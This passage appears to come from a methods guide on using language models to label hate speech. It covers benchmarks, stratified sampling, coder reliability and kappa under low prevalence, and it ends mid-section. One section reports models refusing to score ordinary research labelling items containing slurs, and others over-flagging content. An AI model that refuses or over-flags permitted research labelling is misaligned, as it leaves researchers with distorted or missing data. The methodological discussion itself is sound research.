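Paschalides and colleagues ran the most useful recent test, on four English datasets. Dynamic contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated network. HateCheck is a set of constructed test sentences. The table gives macro-F1 for classifying text as hate or non-hate, with each dataset's definition in the prompt. Jev is a "decision model", a type introduced in September 2026 that picks from a list of allowed answers and writes no text. CoPE is a small moderation model that applies whatever policy the user supplies.

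| | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Jev | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| CoPE | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same dataset | 0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | – |

The near-perfect scores on HateCheck are weak evidence of how well models label real posts, because HateCheck's sentences are short and clear by design. On the two datasets of real posts, the small trained classifier, DistilBERT, did better than the general models, but it transferred badly to other datasets. After training on MHS, it scored 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck. A classifier trained on someone else's dataset is therefore a risky choice for a new study, even if its published score is high.

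Average scores also hide which kinds of error a model makes. On HateXplain, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol's figures were 78% and 64%. Human coders called 31% of these posts hateful, but simply counting the flagged posts would give about 59% with Luna and 38% with Sol. When the models also had to separate offensive from hateful posts, Sol labelled 42% of the offensive ones as hate. A simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences scored higher than Sol on this three-way task (0.64 against 0.60). Some of its advantage may come from learning the coders' habits, including their mistakes, which no general model could infer from a definition.

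Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models on a harder problem, sorting implicit hate into six categories. Claude Opus 5 did best with a macro-F1 of 0.60, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 0.57. The best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, reached 0.48, and Mistral Medium's 0.18 was barely above guessing. In 2023, another team had scored 0.63 with RoBERTa, a small model they trained on labelled examples. Price was a poor guide to performance, as the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored lower on implicit hate than both Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all tasks, Fable 5.1 cost $7.90 per 1,000 texts, Opus 5 $6.08 and Gemini 3.8 Flash $0.86. These are old public datasets, so the texts and their labels may have been in the models' training data. Scores on a researcher's own unpublished posts could well be lower.

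McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled comparison of open-weight models in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*. They gave six models, released between July 2024 and August 2025, the same instructions on the same hardware. The four tasks came from political science and did not include hate speech. Average F1 differed by more than 0.15 between the best and worst models, and a different model did best on each task. GPT OSS, the smallest at 20 billion parameters, tied for the best average. In the DeepSeek R1 family, the 8-billion version beat several larger ones, possibly because the developers built the different sizes on different underlying models. Size did not predict energy use either. DeepSeek R1 used about twenty times as much energy as Llama 3.1 with the same 70 billion parameters.

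McLaren and colleagues recommend listing the models that the budget and hardware allow, running each with plain instructions on a human-coded sample, and picking the best. They suggest adding examples only after that, and trying other prompt styles last. For hate speech, researchers should compare precision and recall as well as F1, since Luna and Sol differ widely in how readily they flag content.

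### Seven systems, one set of sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured how much systems differ on the same text. They tested OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, Google's Perspective API, and four general-purpose models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

A program built the sentences from parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hateful phrase, usually followed by one of 70 calls for exclusion or harm. The groups ranged from races and religions to occupations, ideologies and "anti-vaxxers", and some of the names were slurs. This produced 958,500 hateful sentences, although the paper mentions 55 hateful phrases and that total requires 54. Another 318,750 sentences were positive and 60,000 were neutral, bringing the total to about 1.3 million.

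Every system returned a score from 0 to 1, and all except Perspective also returned a yes-or-no label. On the hateful sentences, the average score was 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint, 0.80 for Mistral Large, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Perspective, with the others in between. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2.

The systems agreed most on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least on groups defined by education, class or interests. Average scores for sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's endpoint to 0.94 with Mistral's, and for Christians from 0.59 to 0.97. The systems agreed more on sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur, with every system at 0.81 or above.

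Part of this spread comes from comparing scores that measure different things. Perspective measures toxicity, the endpoints report confidence that a text breaks a rule, and the general models gave a rating. Fasching and Lelkes also left the definition of hate speech out of the prompt, because they wanted to test what each system treats as hate speech by default. Whether contempt for "woke people" counts as hate depends on the codebook, so a low score isn't necessarily wrong. A researcher who supplies a codebook should see less divergence between general models, but most endpoints don't accept one.

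Fasching and Lelkes also estimated each system's threshold, the score at which it became more likely than not to answer "hate". The threshold was the same for every group with the endpoints (0.63 for Mistral's and 0.40 for OpenAI's) but varied by group with the general models. Claude and GPT-4o had thresholds near zero for some slurs, so they flagged nearly every sentence containing one, whatever score they gave it. Mistral Large had a threshold of about 0.4 for Christians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. A researcher who asks a general model for a score and applies a single cutoff may therefore get different labels from one who asks for a yes or no.

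The systems disagreed most on positive sentences that contained slurs. When "All [slur] are great people" contained a racial slur against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Most systems scored positive sentences without slurs near zero. But Mistral's endpoint gave over 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members, apparently because of the group's name, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 or less. A study that counts reclaimed slurs or praise for extremist groups could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these systems it used.

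Synthetic sentences suit this comparison because only one part changes at a time. If a score drops when "Asians" replaces another group in an otherwise identical sentence, the group's name caused the drop. With real posts, the wording, topic and author would differ as well. But synthetic sentences can't be used to estimate how often a system errs on a real platform. They aren't part of a thread, they contain no irony, coded language or dialect, and every combination counts equally, however rarely anyone would write it. Of every 71 hateful sentences, 70 contain a call for hostility or harm, a far higher proportion than among hateful posts in general. The sentences also have no human labels, so the study can show that the systems disagree but not which one is right.

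### Refusals and the effects of safety training

Developers train general models to avoid producing harmful text, and this training can interfere with labelling, most visibly when a model refuses to answer. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, so Fasching and Lelkes warn readers to treat its results with caution. In their historical comparison, Ibrahim and Zaki list a score of 0.04 for GPT-4 on the implicit hate task in 2023, far below what guessing would score, probably because most of its answers were unusable.

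Refusals distort prevalence estimates because they are concentrated among hateful posts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts (10%) are hateful, and a model refuses to label 30 of the hateful posts and 10 of the others but labels the rest correctly. Dropping the refusals gives a prevalence of 70 / 960 = 7.3%. Counting them as "not hateful" gives 7%, and counting them as hateful gives 11%. The sound approach is to send refused posts to human coders and report how many there were. If refusals are common, another model is a better choice.

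Safety training may also make a model too quick to flag content. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reported that LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old, were excessively sensitive to implicit hate. Luna's results on HateXplain show that over-flagging persists in at least one 2026 model, though nobody has shown that safety training is the cause. Safety training might also explain the near-zero thresholds for slurs, but nobody has shown that either.

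Choosing a model with little safety training may not make labels more accurate, even if safety training biases them. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared "censored" models, which have strong safety training, with "uncensored" ones, which have little. The censored models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1% on the study's strict measure) and changed their answers less when the prompt gave them a political persona. Both kinds handled irony badly, were less accurate for some target groups than others, and overstated their certainty.

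Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) found that censored models detected hate speech better than uncensored ones. The published version of the paper reports a gap of 5 points, down from about 15 in an earlier version, which gave the censored models 78.7%. The earlier version leaned towards crediting safety training, describing safety alignment as a strong ideological anchor. The published version instead attributes the difference to "censorship-as-deployed", meaning the models as people actually use them. This interpretation is better because models sold or shared as censored and uncensored can differ in many other ways. Isolating the effect of safety training would require training two copies of one model that differ only in that respect. For now, the result gives researchers little reason to seek out an uncensored model, except perhaps to avoid refusals.

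### Temperature and the form of the answer

Temperature changes how often a model picks its less likely answer. If the two labels have probabilities p and 1 − p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the first has

p_T = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

If a model gives a borderline post a 0.6 probability of being labelled "hateful", two runs at temperature 1 disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At temperature 0.2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the runs disagree 21% of the time. For a clear case with a probability of 0.99, they disagree only 2% of the time even at temperature 1. Low temperature therefore stabilises labels mainly for borderline posts, and it does so by hiding how uncertain those labels are. Researchers who want to find these posts can run the model several times at a higher temperature and send posts whose labels differ between runs to human coders.

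"Default temperature" is not a sufficient description, because defaults differ. In McLaren and colleagues' test, they ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output, because small rounding differences can change a close decision. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), changing the order in which the computer processed requests changed 35 labels for whether a model's reply was a refusal. These changes nearly cancelled out, with 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. Individual labels can therefore be less stable than the prevalence computed from them.

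Most researchers want a single word or number as output. They can ask for it in the prompt, or have the software block every other token, which is called constrained decoding. Ibrahim and Zaki found that this kind of restriction changed accuracy by less than a point and still let through a few invalid answers. It keeps the data tidy but can conceal refusals. Suppose a model has a 0.90 probability of starting a refusal, 0.06 of answering "1" and 0.04 of answering "0". If the software blocks everything else, the probability of "1" rises to 0.6, and the stored label doesn't show that the model would probably have refused. A pilot run without the restriction shows how common such cases are. Researchers can also inspect the probabilities if they use a local model, but none of the 19 interfaces in Ibrahim and Zaki's test returned usable ones.

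The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found these statements unreliable, but some newer models do better. In Ibrahim and Zaki's test, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for three Claude models, against 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reliable confidence can save money, since a cheap model can label the posts where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a more expensive one. Keeping Jev's confident labels and sending the other posts to Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly matched Gemini's accuracy at 56% of its cost. But when recognising empathy, Jev was highly confident about most texts and wrong about 62% of those. Researchers therefore need to check whether confidence is reliable for each new category, including hate speech, which was not among the tasks behind these figures.

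### Reasoning, examples and split questions

A model can write out its reasoning before it gives a label, either because the researcher prompts it to or because its developers trained it to. This can help with sarcasm or quotation, but the average benefit is small. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested seven reasoning methods on ten models, using five classification datasets, including one on sarcasm but none on hate speech. The simpler methods typically added 1 to 3 points on large models. More elaborate methods often did no better than a direct answer, and sometimes lowered small models' scores. Many methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens.

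McLaren and colleagues found larger effects in both directions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.64 on a task about climate speeches, but cut DeepSeek R1's from 0.71 to 0.47 on a task about the tone of economic news. DeepSeek R1 already reasons before answering, so the extra instruction may have led it to change correct answers. Reasoning can also use up the space allowed for output. In Ibrahim and Zaki's first run, two models returned many empty answers for this reason, so the researchers had to turn reasoning down or off.

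The effect of adding labelled examples to the prompt is just as unpredictable. It raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68, but the scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples, fell by 0.04 and 0.03 on average.

Splitting the definition into separate questions works less well than the checklist results in the previous section suggest. Paschalides and colleagues asked, for instance, whether a text targets people for an innate characteristic and whether it is abusive, and counted it as hate only if both answers were yes. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. Neither GPT model showed a reliable gain, and Luna's score fell by 6 points on MHS. The extra help built into Girón and colleagues' checklist may explain the difference. Split questions are still useful for finding out why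 a model flagged a post.

### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 at 4 bits. Researchers who run models locally often use a 4-bit version, sometimes without noticing, because their software downloads it by default.

Direct evidence on how compressing a model (quantization) affects its hate speech labels is lacking. McLaren and colleagues used 4-bit versions throughout, which made their comparison fair but can't show how compression affected performance. On general multiple-choice questions, *Attestable Audits* (2025) measured 56.2% accuracy at 4 bits and 57.5% at 8. At 2 bits, most of the loss in accuracy came from invalid answers. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 8-bit versions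 mostly matched the originals on measures of social bias, while stronger compression shifted the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found in preliminary tests with a political questionnaire that quantization mattered less than language, the wording of the instructions or the persona.

These results suggest that 8-bit versions are fairly safe to use and 4-bit versions need checking. Refusals are especially important to check, because *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* estimates that 4-bit storage lowered the rate at which eight small models refused harmful requests by 3.6 percentage points. If the same is true of labelling requests, a compressed model could label posts that the original would have refused to label.

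Researchers can check whether compressing a model affects its labelling by running the compressed and uncompressed versions on the same sample and comparing the share of posts each flags. Counting changed labels alone would mislead. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) shows that perturbations with no overall effect also change many individual results, though 4-bit compression changed about twice as many. Running the uncompressed model again with the posts in a different order gives a baseline for the number of changed labels.

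### Several posts in one prompt

Putting several posts in one prompt saves money because the codebook appears only once per prompt. With a codebook of 1,500 tokens and posts of 50 tokens each, labelling one post at a time takes 1,550 input tokens per post, while labelling 20 posts per prompt takes 125 per post.

Despite the saving, batching can introduce errors because the model reads all the posts before it answers. A mildly rude post may be labelled harmless after ten violent ones, or hateful after ten friendly ones. The model may also skip a post, so that every later label is attached to the wrong text. Paschalides and colleagues sent each text separately, as did the Twitter study, so their accuracy figures don't apply to batches.

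Researchers who need the savings from batching should first label a sample one post at a time, twice, then in batches, and then in batches with the posts shuffled. If the labels differ more between the two batched runs than between the two single-post runs, neighbouring posts are affecting the result. The program should give each post an identifier, require the model to repeat it beside the label, and reject any batch in which the identifiers don't match. Researchers should also randomly mix posts from the groups or periods they are comparing within each batch, because neighbouring posts could otherwise create a difference between those groups or periods.

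## Building the human-coded sample

To test a model and prompt, researchers need posts that people have labelled without the model's help. The posts should come from the collection under study, because precision and recall change with the platform, the period and the prevalence of hate.

### How many posts are enough

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of hateful posts in the sample, however many posts it has in all. At 10% prevalence, 500 random posts contain about 50 hateful ones. If the model catches 40 of them, its recall is 0.80, with a 95% margin of error of

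1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.11

True recall could therefore plausibly be between 0.69 and 0.91. At 1% prevalence, the same 500 posts contain about five hateful ones. If the model catches four, recall is again 0.80, but the exact 95% interval, 0.28 to 0.99, is so wide that the researcher learns almost nothing about true recall.

Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 hateful posts. To find them by random sampling, coders would have to read about 2,460 posts at 10% prevalence, 24,600 at 1%, and 85,000 at the 0.29% in the Twitter study.

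Precision takes much less work to estimate than recall, as Wei, Zufall and Jia explain in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023). For precision, coders only need to read a random sample of the posts that the model flagged. For recall, they also have to look for misses among the unflagged posts, where perhaps one in a thousand is hateful.

### Oversampling likely hate

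Coders find more hateful posts if they read more of the posts that are likely to be hateful. In stratified sampling, a cheap classifier first scores the whole collection. The researcher then divides it into groups, or strata, by score and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a collection has 20,000 posts and coders read 500 from each of two strata:

| | High-scoring posts | Low-scoring posts |
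|---|---|---|
| Posts in the collection | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Posts coded | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each coded post | 8 | 32 |
| Hateful posts found | 50 | 1 |
| Hateful posts the model flagged | 42 | 0 |
| Harmless posts the model flagged | 60 | 10 |

The weight is the number of posts in the stratum divided by the number coded, so it gives how many posts each coded post represents. Recall is then

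recall = Σₕ wₕ × (hateful posts flagged in stratum h) / Σₕ wₕ × (hateful posts found in stratum h)

which here is (8 × 42) / (8 × 50 + 32 × 1) = 0.78. Without the weights, it would be 0.82. The error is larger for the other measures: weighting lowers precision from 0.38 to 0.30 and prevalence from 5.1% to 2.2%.

A random sample of 1,000 posts from this collection would contain about 22 hateful ones instead of 51. Stratifying reduces the margin of error for recall only from about 17 points to about 14, because the single hateful post found among the low-scoring ones counts as 32. Estimated recall would have been 0.84 if coders had found no hateful posts there, and 0.72 if they had found two. Coding only high-scoring posts would avoid this instability, but it would leave out misses among the low-scoring posts, which the test is meant to find.

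Wei and colleagues measured how much stratified sampling could reduce human coding, using 1.7 million comments from news sites. They estimated how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed. The best stratified designs needed about half as much coding as random sampling, while the worst didn't reduce it. The researchers recommend making strata of equal size, coding a small pilot sample in each, and using the results to allocate the rest. For a simple prevalence estimate, the best number to code in a stratum is proportional to Nₕ√[pₕ(1 − pₕ)], where Nₕ is its size and pₕ its share of hateful posts. If the classifier that scores the posts is poor, the design is less efficient but the estimate isn't biased, because people still decide the labels.

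Stratified sampling can help more when the scores separate the categories well. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which does not concern hateful content, drawing 60 texts from each of ten strata reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

Keyword searches are riskier. Silcock and Löwe (2026) note in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that statistical corrections for classifier errors require every post to have a known, positive chance of selection. A post without any of the keywords has no chance. The keywords can also favour one kind of hate. Silcock and Löwe trained a classifier to find hate against religious groups, starting from examples that all targeted Muslims. When they added labels for the posts the classifier was least sure about, it found only 2% of the hate against other religions in the test set, compared with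 55% when they added labels for posts unlike those already labelled. The two methods' F1 scores barely reflected this gap. A researcher can still use keywords to define one stratum, provided coders also read a random sample of the posts without them.

Public datasets are usually enriched with hate too. The three that Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) use in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* contain 26% to 29% hate. In *HateDay*, an earlier paper from the Twitter project, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on such datasets and on random tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the public datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because hate is rarer in random tweets, but the public score would still have been a very poor forecast of performance on them. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of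 Nigerian Twitter, avoided the problem by training on an oversampled set and evaluating on a separate random sample of tweets.

### Who should code, and how many

When hate is rare, a single coder's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are hateful and a careful coder marks 2% of the harmless ones as hateful. That adds about 20 false cases, twice the number of real ones. If three coders make such mistakes independently, the majority will mislabel only about one harmless post. Two coders can label everything and a third can settle their disagreements, which gives the same majority labels for less money. More coders won't help if they all misread the codebook in the same way.

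Three independent labels per post also help in deciding whether a model can replace a coder. With only two, the comparison mostly shows which coder the model resembles more, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), requires at least three labels per post but allows different people to label different posts. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. That is too few for rare hate unless it is oversampled.

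Studies disagree about whether to spend extra money on more coders per post or on more posts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when one person rated each item than when two people rated half as many items. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which included toxicity data, found that using as many as 100 raters per item could make some comparisons more sensitive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters per item for a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for different raters working on different batches. The right choice probably depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Three coders per post are usually enough for a majority label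 under a clear codebook, and extra money is better spent on more posts. Estimating what share of the public would call a post hateful takes dozens of people per post.

Coders need to know the language, the local politics and the slurs in use. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) recruited people who understood Myanmar's politics but weren't necessarily experts on hate speech. Working in pairs, they independently labelled 100 posts a day for four days, and their raw agreement rose from 69% to 93%. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues had coders label practice sets of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. The practice posts came from public datasets and contained a much higher proportion of hate than the random tweets that followed. In the later, larger study, coders agreed only moderately on random tweets, so passing a training threshold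 doesn't guarantee the same agreement on the real task.

### One rule or many opinions

Coders can disagree about a post because one of them misapplied the codebook or because they have different views of what is hateful. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should choose in advance between prescriptive coding, in which everyone applies one written rule and sets personal opinion aside, and descriptive coding, in which everyone gives their own opinion and the labels work like survey responses.

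Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 for the detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition. The short definition therefore produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. Many LLM prompts contain little more than such a definition, so a human sample coded using the same text may mostly reflect the coders' personal opinions.

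Whether coders apply one rule or give their own opinions affects what a label means. When they apply one rule, a correct label exists in principle, and disagreement points to a coder's mistake or a gap in the codebook. In an opinion survey, disagreement is a finding that a majority label would discard, so researchers should judge a model on how well it predicts the share of people who call each post hateful.

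Most studies that count hateful posts need the prescriptive approach, because their claims depend on a stated definition. Researchers should still keep every coder's label. Piot and colleagues analysed datasets that included posts with three coders. All three coders agreed on 69% of these posts in HateXplain, 70% in MHS and 87% in DETESTS, a Spanish dataset. For about three in ten of these posts in the two English datasets, the label treated as correct is a two-to-one vote.

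Votes can also depend on who the coders are. Research reviewed by Röttger and colleagues found that non-Black coders were more likely than Black coders to rate African American English as toxic. Young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, studied 170 coders and linked their hate labels to individual differences such as age and personality.

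Detailed guidelines reduce these differences but don't remove them. In one study in the same review, prompts that drew attention to dialect reduced racial bias in the labels but didn't eliminate it. If all the coders share a background, a model that agrees with them may just be making the same mistakes. Researchers should recruit a varied team, including members of the groups that the posts attack, even when all the coders apply the same rule. A small team still can't represent public opinion. One survey in the review had 641 people rate toxicity, but it covered only 15 posts.

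### Whether coders agree with themselves

One person's label for the same post can change over time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual speakers of German and English to label 96 posts, and again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who finished both rounds and passed the attention checks gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Half the posts reappeared in the other language, but this doesn't explain the changes, because agreement was slightly lower (72.3%) for posts shown in the same language both times.

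Individual consistency ranged from 20% to 92%. With two possible answers, someone labelling at random would usually repeat about half or more of their labels, so the person at 20% may have mixed up the options. The group's majority label was more consistent, staying the same for 88.4% of posts.

These coders received only a short definition and one example of each label, in keeping with the descriptive approach. Trained coders may do much better. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which closely supervised experts labelled abusive language with a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. In *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues found that studies rarely report self-agreement.

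Researchers can measure each coder's consistency by returning some posts to the queue unannounced after at least two weeks. The repeated labels also help explain disagreements between coders. If two coders disagree about a post and both repeat their labels, they probably hold different views or read the rule differently. If both change their labels, the post itself is probably ambiguous, and researchers can't expect any model to match its label reliably.

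### Keeping models out of the human labels

Showing coders a model's suggestions spoils the sample as a test of that model, even if it seems an easy way to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 350 crowd workers and 7,000 annotations. The workers assigned themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

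When people labeled without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of five people chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When people saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the independent labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions.

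The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 excerpts to 19. Workers felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster. Because everyone saw the same suggestions, coders would also agree more often, making the labels look more reliable.

Schroeder and colleagues didn't test hate speech, and crowd workers may be easier to influence than trained coders. Still, experts in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopted 60% of the details that an AI system had extracted from texts. That alone doesn't show undue influence, since many of those details may have been right. For a validation sample, it's safest to hide the model's labels and scores from coders, and to mix the strata so that coders can't guess which posts the classifier ranked highly.

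Crowd workers can also use LLMs to do the task. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used LLMs for a summarising task. In a later experiment, described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), up to 24% used LLMs even after researchers had asked them not to. In a survey of researchers reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers had noticed LLM use.

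These figures all come from writing tasks. Labelling takes one click, so workers have less reason to get help from a model, but those who do leave no suspicious text behind. If they use the model under test, the researcher will be comparing the model with itself. Warnings, attention checks and blocking copy and paste are common precautions, but none is reliable. Very fast answers are a useful sign of careless work, whatever the cause. For a sample of a thousand posts, a few trained coders the team knows are better than an anonymous crowd.

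### Posts the model may already know

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test material. Public hate speech datasets have been online for years, often with their labels, so a model may reproduce a label from its training data instead of applying the codebook.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) tested GPT-4 on 27 tasks from 11 password-protected datasets rather than on public benchmarks. The labels were generally good, but performance varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset. This variation supports testing each new category separately. The study doesn't show how much contamination had inflated earlier scores, because its tasks were different.

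The best protection against memorisation is a sample of posts written after the model's training data ends, with labels that have never been online. Studies of older events can't use such posts, because a sample from 2026 would be a poor test of labels for tweets from 2022. Their main safeguard is new, private labels. Even if the model was trained on the tweets, it can't have memorised labels that didn't exist yet. Researchers should also avoid putting the labels into any service that may train on its users' input. If they publish the sample, later models may learn from it, so controlled access is better than an open download.

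### The welfare of coders

Reading hateful posts can be distressing, particularly for people from the groups under attack, whose knowledge a study may need most. One of the better arguments for automation is that people have to read fewer of these posts. Each *HateDay* coder labelled 20,000 tweets, whereas a team that uses an LLM classifier might need people to read only one or two thousand. But oversampling makes a sample more distressing to read. The stratified example above contains 51 hateful posts, compared with about 22 in a random sample of the same size.

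Abercrombie and colleagues warned participants about the content before they accepted the task, in the information sheet and on the consent form. Each round took under 30 minutes, the pay was above the living wage, and anyone could leave at any time and still be paid for completed work. Longer projects can add daily limits, regular breaks and access to counselling.

Coders should also be free to skip a post. The researcher should record it as skipped and pass it to another coder who is willing to read it. Coders will probably skip the worst posts most often, so dropping skipped posts or counting them as harmless would lower the measured prevalence, just as a model's refusals do.

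## Measuring agreement between the model and human coders

Many papers summarize how well the model's labels match the human labels with one number, usually accuracy, F1 or kappa. For rare categories such as hate speech, that number can change several-fold even when the model stays the same.

### How prevalence changes kappa

The model from the earlier example catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The table shows its scores on three collections that differ only in their share of hateful posts.

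| Share of posts that are hateful | Raw agreement | Precision | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.89 |

Kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.12 although the model treats each kind of post as before. To see why, write p for prevalence, r for recall, f for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the model flags) and q = pr + (1 − p)f for the share of all posts it flags. For a yes-or-no label, kappa is then

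κ = 2p(1 − p)(r − f) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

As hateful content becomes rarer, kappa falls towards zero because its numerator approaches zero while its denominator approaches f, the model's false-positive rate. To keep a kappa of 0.53 at 1% prevalence, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 1.2%.

Kappa is rightly low at 1% prevalence, because about 93 of every 100 flagged posts are harmless. But this means that kappa depends on the collection of posts as well as on the model. Two studies' kappas are comparable only if prevalence is similar, and the words that papers attach to ranges of kappa, such as "fair" or "substantial", don't account for prevalence.

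Some researchers therefore prefer AC1, a coefficient developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of posts each coder flags, averaged over the two coders. AC1 avoids the drop, but in the table it rises to 0.89 as the flagged posts become almost worthless.

Agreement scores between human coders also depend on prevalence. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their alpha was nearly the same for whether a text raised commercial issues (0.37) and whether it concerned the art of rulership (0.36), but their raw agreement was 90% for commercial issues and 75% for rulership. Few texts raised commercial issues, so chance alone would have produced most of that 90% agreement. They point out that with so few positive texts among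 100, changing a single label can change alpha dramatically.

### Which figures to report together

The two-by-two table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can compute every other measure from it. Researchers should also report precision and recall with their margins of error, the shares of posts that human coders and the model each labeled hateful, and kappa or alpha next to raw agreement. They should give the same coefficient for pairs of human coders on the same posts, to show how much agreement the task allows.

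If the sample contains extra posts that were likely to be hateful, the counts need weights. In the stratified example from the previous section, kappa is 0.48 without weights and 0.41 with them.

Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) give a good example of such reporting in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, although they studied gossip rather than hate. They report raw agreement and AC1 alongside the kappas from a deliberately balanced sample, and they warn that these kappas are not comparable with those from their other samples.

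Their results also show why agreement between the human annotators matters. When the model judged whether posts were gossip, its kappa was 0.74 with one annotator and 0.44 with the other. The annotators reached 0.53 with each other, so the model was within the range of human disagreement. When it judged whether replies were off topic, its kappas were 0.35 and 0.40. Those values alone could have meant either that the model was applying the category wrongly or that the category was vague. But the annotators reached 0.92 with each other and rejected the same model labels, so the category was clear and the model was applying it wrongly.

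### Two studies that seem to conflict

In the best-known early comparison, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and crowd workers label tweets and news articles for relevance, stance, topic and framing. ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained assistants, which served as the standard, more often than the crowd workers' labels did. Many of the texts were about content moderation, but none of the tasks involved deciding whether a post was hateful. Later evaluations of LLM labelling have had mixed results, and two recent ones seem to reach opposite conclusions.

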